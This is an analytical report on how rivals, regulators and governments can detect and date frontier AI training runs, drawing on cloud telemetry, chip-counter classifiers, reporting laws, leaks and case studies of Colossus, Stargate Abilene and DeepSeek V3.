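The times in the table apply to whoever holds the data, and a rival may wait much longer to get it. American law protects the electricity records of businesses less than those of households, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* notes that authorities can use administrative warrants. A government with such a warrant, or a standing agreement with the utility, might get the readings within days. A competitor or a foreign government would need a leak, a theft or a published study.

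The November 2026 paper reported the Dominion measurements about 16 months after they were taken in July 2025. That delay is nearly twice the 8.6 months that Epoch AI's figures imply for the longest useful training run, so a run that began during the measurements would probably have ended long before outsiders could read about it. The papers also don't name the data centre's operator, so a rival who read them would learn when the site's pattern of power use changed, but not whose work caused the change.

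## Reports from cloud providers, developers and insiders

A utility may see that a data centre's power use has changed, but the cloud provider that runs the building can often tell whose job caused the change and when the job began. The developer knows the start date in advance because its staff choose it. A rival may not learn these dates until months later, if at all.

### What a cloud provider knows

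*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers record. Customers tell the provider up front how many servers they need, with which chips and for how long, so that the provider can reserve them. Providers check the customer's identity and, to maintain their equipment, measure energy use, traffic between servers, and data entering and leaving the cluster. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't collect the customer's code, training data or settings.

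A cloud provider's first sign of a training run is the customer's reservation. Seferis and Fist don't say how far ahead customers book, but anyone who wants thousands of chips at once probably has to reserve them weeks or months in advance. A reservation indicates a run's timing precisely only if the customer is renting the chips for that run. Google's rental at Colossus 2, for example, lasts until June 2029, long enough for many training runs.

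The launch is easier to date. On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns chips to jobs and logs when each job starts and ends, normally to the second. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a tool that reads these logs for every user of one cluster. About 92% of the jobs also had statistics on how they used the machines. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses chip telemetry to measure how evenly a job spreads its work across chips and how steadily it keeps them active. An interruption to a large training run should show up as a sudden drop in activity on all its chips.

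These records also help distinguish a pause from the end of a run. If a customer keeps paying for thousands of idle chips, it probably intends to resume. If it gives them up, the job on that cluster is over, although post-training may continue elsewhere.

A large developer may rent whole servers and use its own scheduler. The provider then has the reservation and the equipment measurements but no job log, so it has to work out when training began from the chips' behaviour.

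### Recognising training from chip counters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether simple measurements are enough to detect hidden training. Nvidia chips continuously report nine quantities, including utilisation, memory use, power, temperature and traffic to the host computer. Reading them doesn't slow the job or reveal the AI model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models. In 421 of the runs, they tried to disguise the training.

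They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as how much the power varied and whether it followed a cycle. A classifier made of 400 decision trees then labelled each window as training or other work, with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training and mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training. With five-second windows, accuracy was still 98.15%, so a provider could plausibly date the start of training on a chip to within seconds.

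The classifier must track how the readings change over time. A simpler test, based on how many calculations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, would mistake some other workloads for training. This ratio tends to be high in training, but 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari tried also fell within the training range.

The error rate matters more at a large site. If none of a site's 10,000 chips is training, a classifier with a 3.06% error rate will still label about 306 of them as training at any moment. Random errors would be easy to deal with, because the provider usually knows which chips belong to the same job, and the classifier would label nearly all the chips in a real training run as training at the same time. But the errors may not be random, like those of the power classifier that mistook prompt reading for training. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge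 that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is much of what a commercial site does.

They also tested no more than eight chips, all in one server. They expect larger jobs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to exchange so much data. Their results suggest the same, since the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training disguised across several chips, even when it had not seen that disguise before. But nobody has yet shown this on a cluster of thousands of chips.

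Disguise works better on a single chip. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Its average accuracy on unseen ordinary disguises was 95.2%. In the last round, the evader could run a copy of the previous classifier alongside the training and switch to other work whenever the copy began to flag the training. The retrained classifier detected only 43% to 87% of new disguises of this kind. The hardest to detect mixed a lot of inference with a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes few parameters. Missing it would matter much less to a rival watching for a frontier run than to a verifier looking for any training at all.

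Mixing in other work also slows the run. Rahman and Tajdari diluted training with up to 20 times as much inference. A training batch needs about three times as much computing as an inference batch of the same size, so if the 20 refers to batches, the run takes longer by a factor of:

(3 + 20) / 3 ≈ 7.7

A 90-day run would then last about 690 days. Seferis and Fist assume that developers will accept at most about 18 months.

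All these results assume that no one has falsified the readings. A cloud provider can trust its own machines, but a developer that owns its cluster could send a verifier false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would take tamper-resistant counters, signed data and protected monitoring software. Their method is therefore much closer to practical use for rented chips than for chips a developer owns.

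### Linking a run split across accounts

A developer can also hide a run's size by dividing it into jobs that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. The jobs might run one after another, each continuing from the previous one's parameters, or run in parallel on different accounts and exchange updates.

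The proposed detection method first labels each job. A job counts as training if the customer says so, or if its total operations, its operations per second and the network speed between its servers all exceed set thresholds. A job that exceeds only one or two of these thresholds counts as potential training. The method then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that follow one another, along with any parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the combined operations or the combined speed is too high.

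The calculation can include jobs that a customer has submitted but not started, so a provider could flag a split run before it begins if the customer has reserved enough of it in advance. If the customer reserves one piece at a time, the total may not look suspicious until the run is well under way.

The speed threshold is meant to prevent this, but it would have to be low. Seferis and Fist want it set so that a frontier model would take at least three to four years to train without exceeding it. For a model that needs 10^26 operations, three years implies:

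10^26 operations / 95 million seconds ≈ 10^18 operations per second

About 1,000 H100s can reach that speed in theory. Many customers with no frontier model could rent that many, so inspectors would have to check many ordinary workloads. Each inspection would also add to the reporting delay. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection.

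Parallel jobs are harder to link if they exchange little data. Researchers have trained small models on four separate servers with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist argue that even this reduced traffic would be visible for a frontier model, and a rough calculation supports them. If a 375-billion-parameter model exchanges two bytes per parameter at each of 210,000 steps, as the first part of K2's pretraining might have done, the total is about 158 million gigabytes. A 500-fold reduction leaves 315,000 gigabytes, which is still a lot to send between two cloud accounts.

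The method fails if the parts of a training run need almost no communication with each other. Seferis and Fist give the example of training independent experts and merging them at the end, though they note that nobody had shown this to work at the frontier. But the K2 Team did something similar with its five experts in post-training. If a developer trained each of five experts with a different provider, there might be no data exchange to detect.

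The paper makes a good case that providers could link most split runs, but it doesn't test this with an experiment. It also assumes that providers share information about large jobs with each other or a regulator, which they only partly do today. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host frontier training, so the technical side should be manageable. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate.

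### What the law requires developers to report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. A general-purpose model falls under the Act's stricter rules once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version in force on 27 July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

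The second condition could give the Commission notice before training starts. According to a recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers allocate computing in advance and so can know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold. If a developer commits the chips 60 days before training starts, the notice could be due 46 days before the start. But the Act doesn't specify how firm a plan has to be before the developer "knows", and a company could argue that it wasn't sure until the run was going well.

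If the two weeks begin only when the model crosses the threshold, the notice comes after training has started. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A cluster of 16,384 H100s would pass 10^25 operations after about 18 days, so the notice would be due by day 32. A cluster of 100,000 would pass it after about three days, so the notice would be due by day 17. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold but doesn't have to say when the run began.

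Other companies and governments may learn of a model much later. The Commission has to publish a list of these models, but Article 52 sets no deadline for adding one and allows trade secrets to be protected.

The US Commerce Department proposed a more direct way to learn about companies' plans. Its draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and on clusters above a certain speed. The reports would have covered their current activity and their plans for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions.

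Quarterly reports would have given the government three to six months' notice of a run planned well ahead, but less notice of one decided on late. The reports were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, so a company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 July would not have had to report it until 15 July, two weeks after the start. In the worst case, the report would have come almost three months after the run began. Rivals would have learned nothing, because the department would have kept all the answers confidential.

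The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and the White House rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025.

American state laws apply mainly to release. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review, but starting a run doesn't trigger a notice. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the developer has to publish a report on the model before or when it deploys it. Large developers also have to publish a general safety framework and review it every year, but this reveals little about the date of any particular run.

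New York's RAISE Act has the same trigger for its report and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have set an earlier trigger by requiring developers to have safety protocols in place before training, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the governor vetoed it.

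Federal arrangements also focus on release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models before public release. If a developer releases a model 45 days after training ends, a review that starts 30 days before release begins 15 days after the run ended.

### Announcements and hiring

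Developers sometimes announce their plans before there is any physical sign of a run. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's next pretraining run was planned for January, which gave rivals one to three months' notice. Satellites and power meters could not have revealed the run that early. But announcements aren't binding, and they can come late, as when OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt only afterwards.

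Companies also choose what to announce. A developer may name an early date to impress investors, or keep quiet because it is worried about regulators or competitors, so silence is weak evidence that no run is planned. Developers can also publish very precise dates once it is too late for these to help a rival react, as the K2 Team did with its training logs.

Hiring can suggest what a company intends to do, but it is a poor guide to when. New staff with experience of large-scale pretraining may spend months on experiments before a final run, or work on several runs over the following years. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that governments could use financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals. A large rental payment is much more useful for timing than hiring is, since the developer has a strong reason to start using the chips soon.

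### Leaks, whistleblowers and spies

An insider can reveal a run as soon as the developer decides on it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few verification methods that are ready to use, because such programmes need no new technology. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, since this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

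The number of people makes a large difference. Suppose *n* people know about a planned run and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it in a given month. The chance of at least one report that month is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one report in a given month is 39% with 500 insiders and 5% with 50. On average, the first report would take about two and a half months with 500 insiders and 20 months with 50, by which time the run would probably be over. Real insiders don't act independently, and no good estimate of *p* exists, but the calculation shows why a secret project would try to keep its team small. Keeping it small may become easier as AI systems do more of the research.

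Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers could raise *p*. Scher points to the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and the think tank IAPS asked the Commerce Department to let individual staff report under the department's 2024 proposal. But these reports would go to an authority, and a competing company might never hear of them.

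Leaks to the press can reach everyone within hours, but they are hard to assess, partly because no one has systematically recorded how early past leaks came or how many were wrong. A source may also know only part of the plan. Someone who hears that "the big run starts next month" may not know whether that means pretraining, a large experiment or a round of RL, and the date may later change. A leak is much more convincing when it agrees with other evidence, such as a large chip rental or a new rhythm in power use.

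Verifiers could also ask insiders directly. Scher notes that the treaty banning chemical weapons gives inspectors the right to interview staff, and that US regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector based at an AI company could hear about a run while staff were still planning it. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews fail if people lie convincingly. Company records are harder to fake and could date a run to the minute, but investigators usually need some suspicion before they can get a warrant to search them, so they may not get the answer until after the run.

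Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the rival's consent. Intercepted messages or a recruited employee could reveal a training run's start date months ahead, and the agency would probably learn of a postponement too if its access lasted. Baker and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well such work succeeds and that third parties find it hard to check. A government that acts on secret evidence may struggle to persuade its allies that a run is under way.

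### From the holder to the rival

| Source | When the holder knows | When a rival learns | How closely it dates the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud reservation | Probably weeks or months before the start | Only if someone shares it | Days if the rental is for one run; poorly if it lasts years |
| Job log or chip counters | Within seconds of the start | Only if someone shares them | Seconds |
| EU notice | Before the start, or up to several weeks after it | When the Commission lists the model, if it does | Poorly; the notice need not give a start date |
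| 2024 US proposal | Six months before to three months after | Never, unless the government disclosed it | Depends on the answers to follow-up questions |
| State transparency report | The developer knows throughout | By release | Poorly |
| Developer's announcement | From the decision | Whenever the developer chooses | Often to the month |
| Leak or whistleblower | From the decision, for some staff | At any time, or never | From a day to several months |

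A domestic regulator has the best chance of getting a provider's data in time. If the provider automatically reported every reservation above a certain size, the regulator could learn of a run weeks before it began. A foreign government would need a spy or an agreement that covered those reports, and most competitors would have neither.

Some competitors can learn more than others because they are also the rival's cloud provider. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all develop models and rent out chips. Such a company may know what a rival has reserved well before a training run starts, and may notice within minutes when the machines become busy. How far its own model developers can use that information depends on its contracts and on whether it keeps its cloud and model businesses separate.

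## Three training efforts reconstructed: what outsiders knew and when

Few outsiders ever see a cloud provider's logs, which can date a training run to the second, so most rely on whatever is public at the time. Three efforts show how much can be public: xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's work on its V3 and R1 models. Some of the facts in these cases were reported only after several months.

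### Colossus: 47 days from announcement to training

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began planning its Memphis site with local officials in early March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI to Develop New Supercomputer in Memphis* (2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory. The public heard about the project only on 5 June. Michigan Public (2024) reported that even a member of the city council, Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, learned of it from the evening news.

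The announcement, the Greater Memphis Chamber's *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024), gave no opening date. It said the project still needed approval from several bodies, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company, so a reader could easily have thought the cluster was far from opening. On 22 July, Musk posted that training had started at about 4:20 that morning on 100,000 H100 chips, according to Tom's Hardware (2024). Hardiman's *Musk says Memphis supercomputer has powered up* (2024) was on the Daily Memphian, a local news site, by 6:46, less than two and a half hours after the start time he gave.

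The table gives each signal's lead time to that stated start, which is negative for evidence that came after it.

| Event | When it happened | When outsiders could know | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with Memphis officials | From early March 2024 | 5 June 2024 | 47 days |
| New road at the factory | 24 April | From that date, in satellite images | Up to 89 days |
| Site announced | 5 June | 5 June | 47 days |
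| First server rack arrives | About 3 July | 28 October | −98 days |
| Training starts, according to Musk | 22 July | The same morning | A few hours after |
| 100,000 chips online, according to Musk | About 1 September | 2 September | −42 days |
| xAI applies for a turbine permit | Winter 2024–25 | That winter | About −6 months |
| Grok 3 pretraining complete, according to Musk | By early January 2025 | Early January | About −165 days |
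| Grok 3 released | About 18 February | The same day | −211 days |
| County grants the turbine permit | 2 July | The same day | −345 days |

The 89 days are largely theoretical. A rival would have needed a reason to watch an old appliance factory, and Epoch AI did not launch its public database of data centres until November 2025. Press accounts also dated the project too late. Fortune (2024) wrote in September that xAI had selected the site only in June, more than a month after the road appeared.

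Build times at other sites would also have misled a rival. xAI later took eight months to get from land clearing to a first running building at Colossus 2, which is fast. Counting eight months from the new road would have given a start in late December, five months after the start Musk stated.

The clearest physical warning was the arrival of the chips. Nvidia (2024) disclosed in October that training began 19 days after the first rack reached the floor, so the rack arrived around 3 July. Someone watching the loading dock could have had almost three weeks' notice, but the press release came out more than three months after training began.

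### How much of Colossus started in July

Musk's post was precise to the minute, but the cluster was probably far from complete at the time. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. That day, Musk posted that the 100,000-chip cluster had come online "this weekend", although in July he had already described training on 100,000 chips.

The power supply is another reason for doubt. Lockwood, whose website catalogues large computing clusters, reports that the site had only 8 MW of grid power in July. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power per H100, so 8 MW would run fewer than 6,000 of them. The site also had gas turbines, with a combined capacity of only about 100 MW by late August. Together, the grid and turbines could run about 78,000 chips, before any allowance for cooling. The substation could carry up to 50 MW,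 so the full 100,000 became plausible only once the site was using most of that 50 MW.

Lockwood also describes four halls of 25,000 chips each and mentions rumours that the halls were not designed to run as a single system. The July job may therefore have used only part of the first hall.

If a run begins with its first full-scale pretraining job, Grok 3's could have started any time from 22 July to early September, or later, so the post narrowed the start to a window of about six weeks at best. A September start fits the usual length of large runs better. Musk announced in early January that pretraining was complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. That was about four months after the full cluster came online and five and a half months after the July post.

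The post was less accurate about when the effort would end. In July, Musk expected to have the world's most powerful AI "by December of this year". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, which was at least six weeks later than he expected.

### A permit that came after the model

An air permit application for a new American site usually gives about a year's notice, but at Colossus, xAI applied only after the turbines were running.

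Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center requested the county's records on the site in July 2024. The county replied on 1 August that it had no applications to build or operate there, and no notes of meetings about the project. Pearson, Adams and colleagues (2024) describe the exchange in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, a letter from community groups and the Center to the county's health officer. They argue that xAI was breaking the law. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) had reported the opposite view two weeks earlier. The legal dispute doesn't affect the timing, because the county had no document for a rival to read either way.

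xAI first sought a permit that winter, about six months after it began running turbines, according to E&E News' *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. Even then, the application became public only because the Daily Memphian obtained a copy, as Hardiman reported in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution*. The county announced its approval on 2 July 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). Grok 3 had by then been available for more than four months.

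The turbines were much easier to find than the paperwork. Pearson and colleagues counted at least 18 using satellite images and could read the make and model of the largest from the property line. A press report on the generators, based on satellite images posted on X, appeared on 24 July 2024, two days after the stated start.

### The second Memphis site

Colossus 2 followed a similar pattern. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI installed and began running 27 turbines for the site between August and December 2025 without an air permit. The turbines were just across the state border in Mississippi, which had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without a permit. By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69 turbines, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, according to Gaffney in *SpaceXAI's Colossus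 data center is fueling a massive backlash*.

Musk's statements about this site were also premature. In January 2026, he announced that it had reached 1 GW. A satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, and Epoch AI estimates that the computers then had 239 MW of power. The site reached 1 GW around June. A rival who believed the announcement would have dated that milestone about five months too early, but could have corrected the error almost immediately by checking a satellite image.

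SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public, which required a detailed filing. In May, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from it in which SpaceX describes its model Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". SpaceX had legal reasons to be careful about that statement, so it is better evidence than a post on X. But the passage gives no start date. The first cluster at the site came online around 19 October 2025, so the run could have begun at any point in the following seven months.

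The same filing disclosed that Anthropic was renting capacity at both Memphis sites. Anthropic now uses all the capacity at the first site. A rival who saw Colossus running at full power this summer would have been watching Anthropic's work, not xAI's.

### Abilene: a visible site and an invisible run

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took longer to build, and outsiders could follow most of the construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each stage using images, filings and company statements.

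| Event | When it happened | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 | 31 May 2024 | From that date, in satellite images |
| Application for a gas power plant | January 2025 | Soon after filing, if posted |
| OpenAI announces the Stargate programme | January 2025 | The same day |
| First server racks arrive | June 2025 | By 30 September 2025 |
| Building 1 running | About 26 September 2025 | 30 September |
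| Building 2 running | About 24 December 2025 | 15 January 2026, from an image |
| OpenAI's chief executive says it is training there | 11 March 2026 | The same day |
| OpenAI tells staff that pretraining of "Spud" is complete | 24 March | The same day, through a leak |
| GPT-5.5 released | 23 April | The same day |
| OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene | 29 April | The same day |
| Buildings 3 and 4 running | About 23 May | Around that date |
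| Buildings 5 and 6 delivered | By 10 September | 10 September |
| Buildings 7 and 8 running | About 1 November | Estimated from earlier buildings |

Land clearing began 483 days, or about 16 months, before the first building was fully running. As at Colossus, the gas paperwork came late. Lockwood reports that the application for a 360.5 MW plant arrived in January 2025, seven months after clearing began but still about eight months before the first building was running.

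OpenAI did not hide the site, and it announced five more at a press event there on 23 September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders still had to work out which halls were ready. An image of Building 2 from September shows construction equipment outside, and one from 15 January shows a building that looks finished. From those images alone, the building could have been completed at any point in a 111-day window. Epoch AI chose 24 December because a state filing gave that as the expected completion date for the data halls.

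Company statements helped more with the later buildings. In January, Epoch AI thought Building 3 was on track to open within about three months. In March, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, but relatively few cars stood outside. On 22 April, Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore moved its estimate for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. Buildings 5 and 6 were unconfirmed on 28 July, but an Oracle executive told investors on 10 September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, which narrowed the opening date of those two to a 44-day window.

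Epoch AI's forecast for the whole Abilene campus was three to four months too early. In November 2025, it expected the site to pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026. At its estimate of 147 MW per building, that required seven buildings, and Epoch AI now thinks the seventh opened around 1 November.

### What OpenAI was training, and when

The first public evidence of a run at Abilene came on 11 March 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a conference that the company was "training right now" on a model he hoped would be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, a running log of statements about OpenAI's plans, dates the remark to 12 March and says the model was probably GPT-6. That was wrong; the model was very likely GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released six weeks later.

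A leak followed on 24 March, when The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* reported that OpenAI had told staff it had completed the "initial development" of its next major model, code-named Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that, in the same message, OpenAI had said pretraining was finished. It added that Altman expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". The timing proved accurate, as GPT-5.5 came out 30 days after the leak.

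Some outside analysts at first doubted that Spud was GPT-5.5. A month seemed too short to take a new model from the end of pretraining to release, so they suspected that Spud was a larger model still to come. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that the two were the same. Either post-training was unusually quick or pretraining had ended some time before Altman told staff.

SemiAnalysis reported in April that the work at Abilene was RL, not pretraining. If so, Altman's remark in March referred to a late stage of the run, and most of the pretraining took place somewhere else. A rival with perfect satellite coverage of Abilene would have been watching the wrong site for the first part of the run. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published six days after the release, confirms that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, but not which stages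 or when.

The public evidence therefore places the start of full-scale work at Abilene between 26 September 2025, when Building 1 was ready, and 11 March 2026, a window of 166 days. The whole run could have started earlier. Its end is much clearer, because the last training must have happened before the release on 23 April and probably happened after the leak on 24 March.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1: no site to watch

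DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3's pretraining used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, for about 2.66 million chip-hours. That works out to about 54 days.

At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, the job would have needed about 2.9 MW, or 4 MW with cooling. That is well under the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably recognise a data centre. A single hall at Colossus could have held twelve such jobs. Even if a rival had found the building, a job that small could have been one of many running inside it.

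The report disclosed how long pretraining took, but not when it began. If the 54 days ran without a break, they began no later than 2 November 2024, but the report doesn't establish the earliest they could have begun. The first public evidence of the run was the finished model, so the lead time was at best −54 days and there was no warning before release.

R1 gave outsiders a little more notice. DeepSeek had put a preview of the reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, two months before the full release. By late December, anyone could also read how few chips V3 had needed. Yet senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised" by the January release, according to an article in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). According to the article,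 this suggested that US intelligence agencies had not warned them.

The officials' surprise is weaker evidence of a failure to detect the run than it may appear. Policymakers can be surprised by something their analysts already know, and some may have preferred to claim surprise. The officials were also reacting to how good the model was for its cost, which they could not have learned from even a perfect log of the run's dates. AI Frontiers similarly argues that chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress because better algorithms can achieve more with the same equipment. The firmer conclusion about timing is that nothing public revealed V3's pretraining while it was happening.

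### How outsiders learned about DeepSeek's later training

Reports about DeepSeek's more recent work focus more on which chips it used than on when it used them. In 2026, American officials and journalists alleged that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China, but they published no technical evidence.

Some evidence appeared on 12 November in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random starting values, and slight traces of these remain in the finished parameters. The researchers recovered the traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released since April matched Blackwell, while the companies' earlier models matched the previous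 generation of chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the team also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

The method shows which type of chip generated the starting values. It is reasonable to infer that the same type of chip did the training, but the method doesn't show this. Because it needs the published parameters, it can't give any warning before release and doesn't work on models that a company keeps private. It can at most set an earliest date for the run, since training can't begin before that type of chip has been delivered.

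The US government evidently had other sources. In July 2026, it said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). A foreign cloud provider would have had records of when those rentals began, but the public account doesn't show whether the government saw such records or learned of the rentals during the run.

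DeepSeek's next large site should be easier to see. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with plans for at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre DeepSeek is building, almost 80 times as many chips as V3 used. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus imply roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the new site would need about 240 MW, far above the satellite limit. A rival could therefore date DeepSeek's capacity, but a run as small as V3's could still take place there, or elsewhere, without any visible change.

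### Which signals dated the runs

| | Colossus (Grok 3) | Abilene (GPT-5.5) | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public evidence of the run | Owner's post, 22 July 2024 | Chief executive's remark, 11 March 2026 | Model release, 26 December 2024 |
| Time from that evidence to release | 211 days | 43 days | None |
| Window for the start | At least 42 days | 166 days, for work at Abilene | Any time up to 2 November 2024 |
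| Window for the end | About six weeks | About 30 days | Any time up to release |

Construction was the first warning sign at both large American sites, visible to outsiders months before any training, but it was useful only for ruling out dates. No image, permit or grid document showed when any of the three runs started. All the useful dates came from people who worked for the developers, through posts, speeches, leaks and filings, and those people mostly chose when to speak.

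A verifier with a power meter at Colossus might have been better able to check whether the big run began in July or September, because the start of a job on thousands of chips should have produced a recognisable rhythm in the site's power draw. xAI has since used Tesla batteries to smooth the site's load, which would make the check harder. V3's 4 MW would have been easy to measure at the building's own supply, but only for someone who already knew which building it was.

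The misleading signals had different causes. Musk overstated the size of the cluster in July 2024 and January 2026, which made capacity seem to arrive earlier than it did. The pending approvals in Memphis and the missing air permit made it seem further away than it was. At Abilene, the evidence was accurate, but outsiders attached it to the wrong model. Images would have corrected the errors about capacity but not the mistake about GPT-6.

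### What three known cases can't show

All three efforts became famous, which limits what we can learn from them about others. Musk promotes his projects, OpenAI needed public support for Stargate, and DeepSeek published a detailed report. A developer that wanted to hide a run would have done none of these things, and its run would be missing from any list of cases unless someone later exposed it.

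The distortion could be large. Suppose developers carry out 20 large runs, ten openly and ten in secret, and only one of the secret runs ever becomes known. Someone who studied the 11 known runs would find public evidence during training in ten of them, or 91%, while the true share across all 20 would be 50%.

Even a random sample of three runs would give only a very rough estimate of how often usable public evidence appears near a run's start. If it appeared for one of the three, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 1% to 91%.

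The cases also all begin with a run that took place, so they contain no false alarms. Estimating how often capacity signals are misleading would require tracking every site that looked ready for a large run, including those that never hosted one. No complete list of such sites exists, and Epoch AI's database probably leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

Each of these runs also led to a public release, so outsiders knew the latest date the run could have ended. Anthropic, by contrast, decided on 24 February 2026 to deploy its Mythos model internally and still had not announced it when Altman spoke about Abilene on 11 March. A rival dating runs by their releases would not have known during those weeks that Mythos had been trained.

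These lead times reflect only what was publicly known. Intelligence agencies may have known about the V3 run while it was under way, or about Colossus before June 2024, and would have had good reasons not to say so.

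## How much warning a rival needs to react

In all three cases, the first public evidence of the run came from the developer, and only after training had begun. Whether that was too late depends on what a rival wanted to do. A government might get an answer to a question within a month, while building a data centre to match the developer's can take two years.

### How long each response takes

The literature discusses six main responses: private inquiry, inspection, public protest, trade measures, building matching capacity, and sabotage. Governments have rarely tried any of them against a particular training run, so estimates of reaction times have to come from similar cases.

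A private inquiry is usually quickest. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have given companies 30 days to answer questions, and a month is also reasonable in other cases. A foreign government normally has no right to an answer, but an agreement could create that right. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

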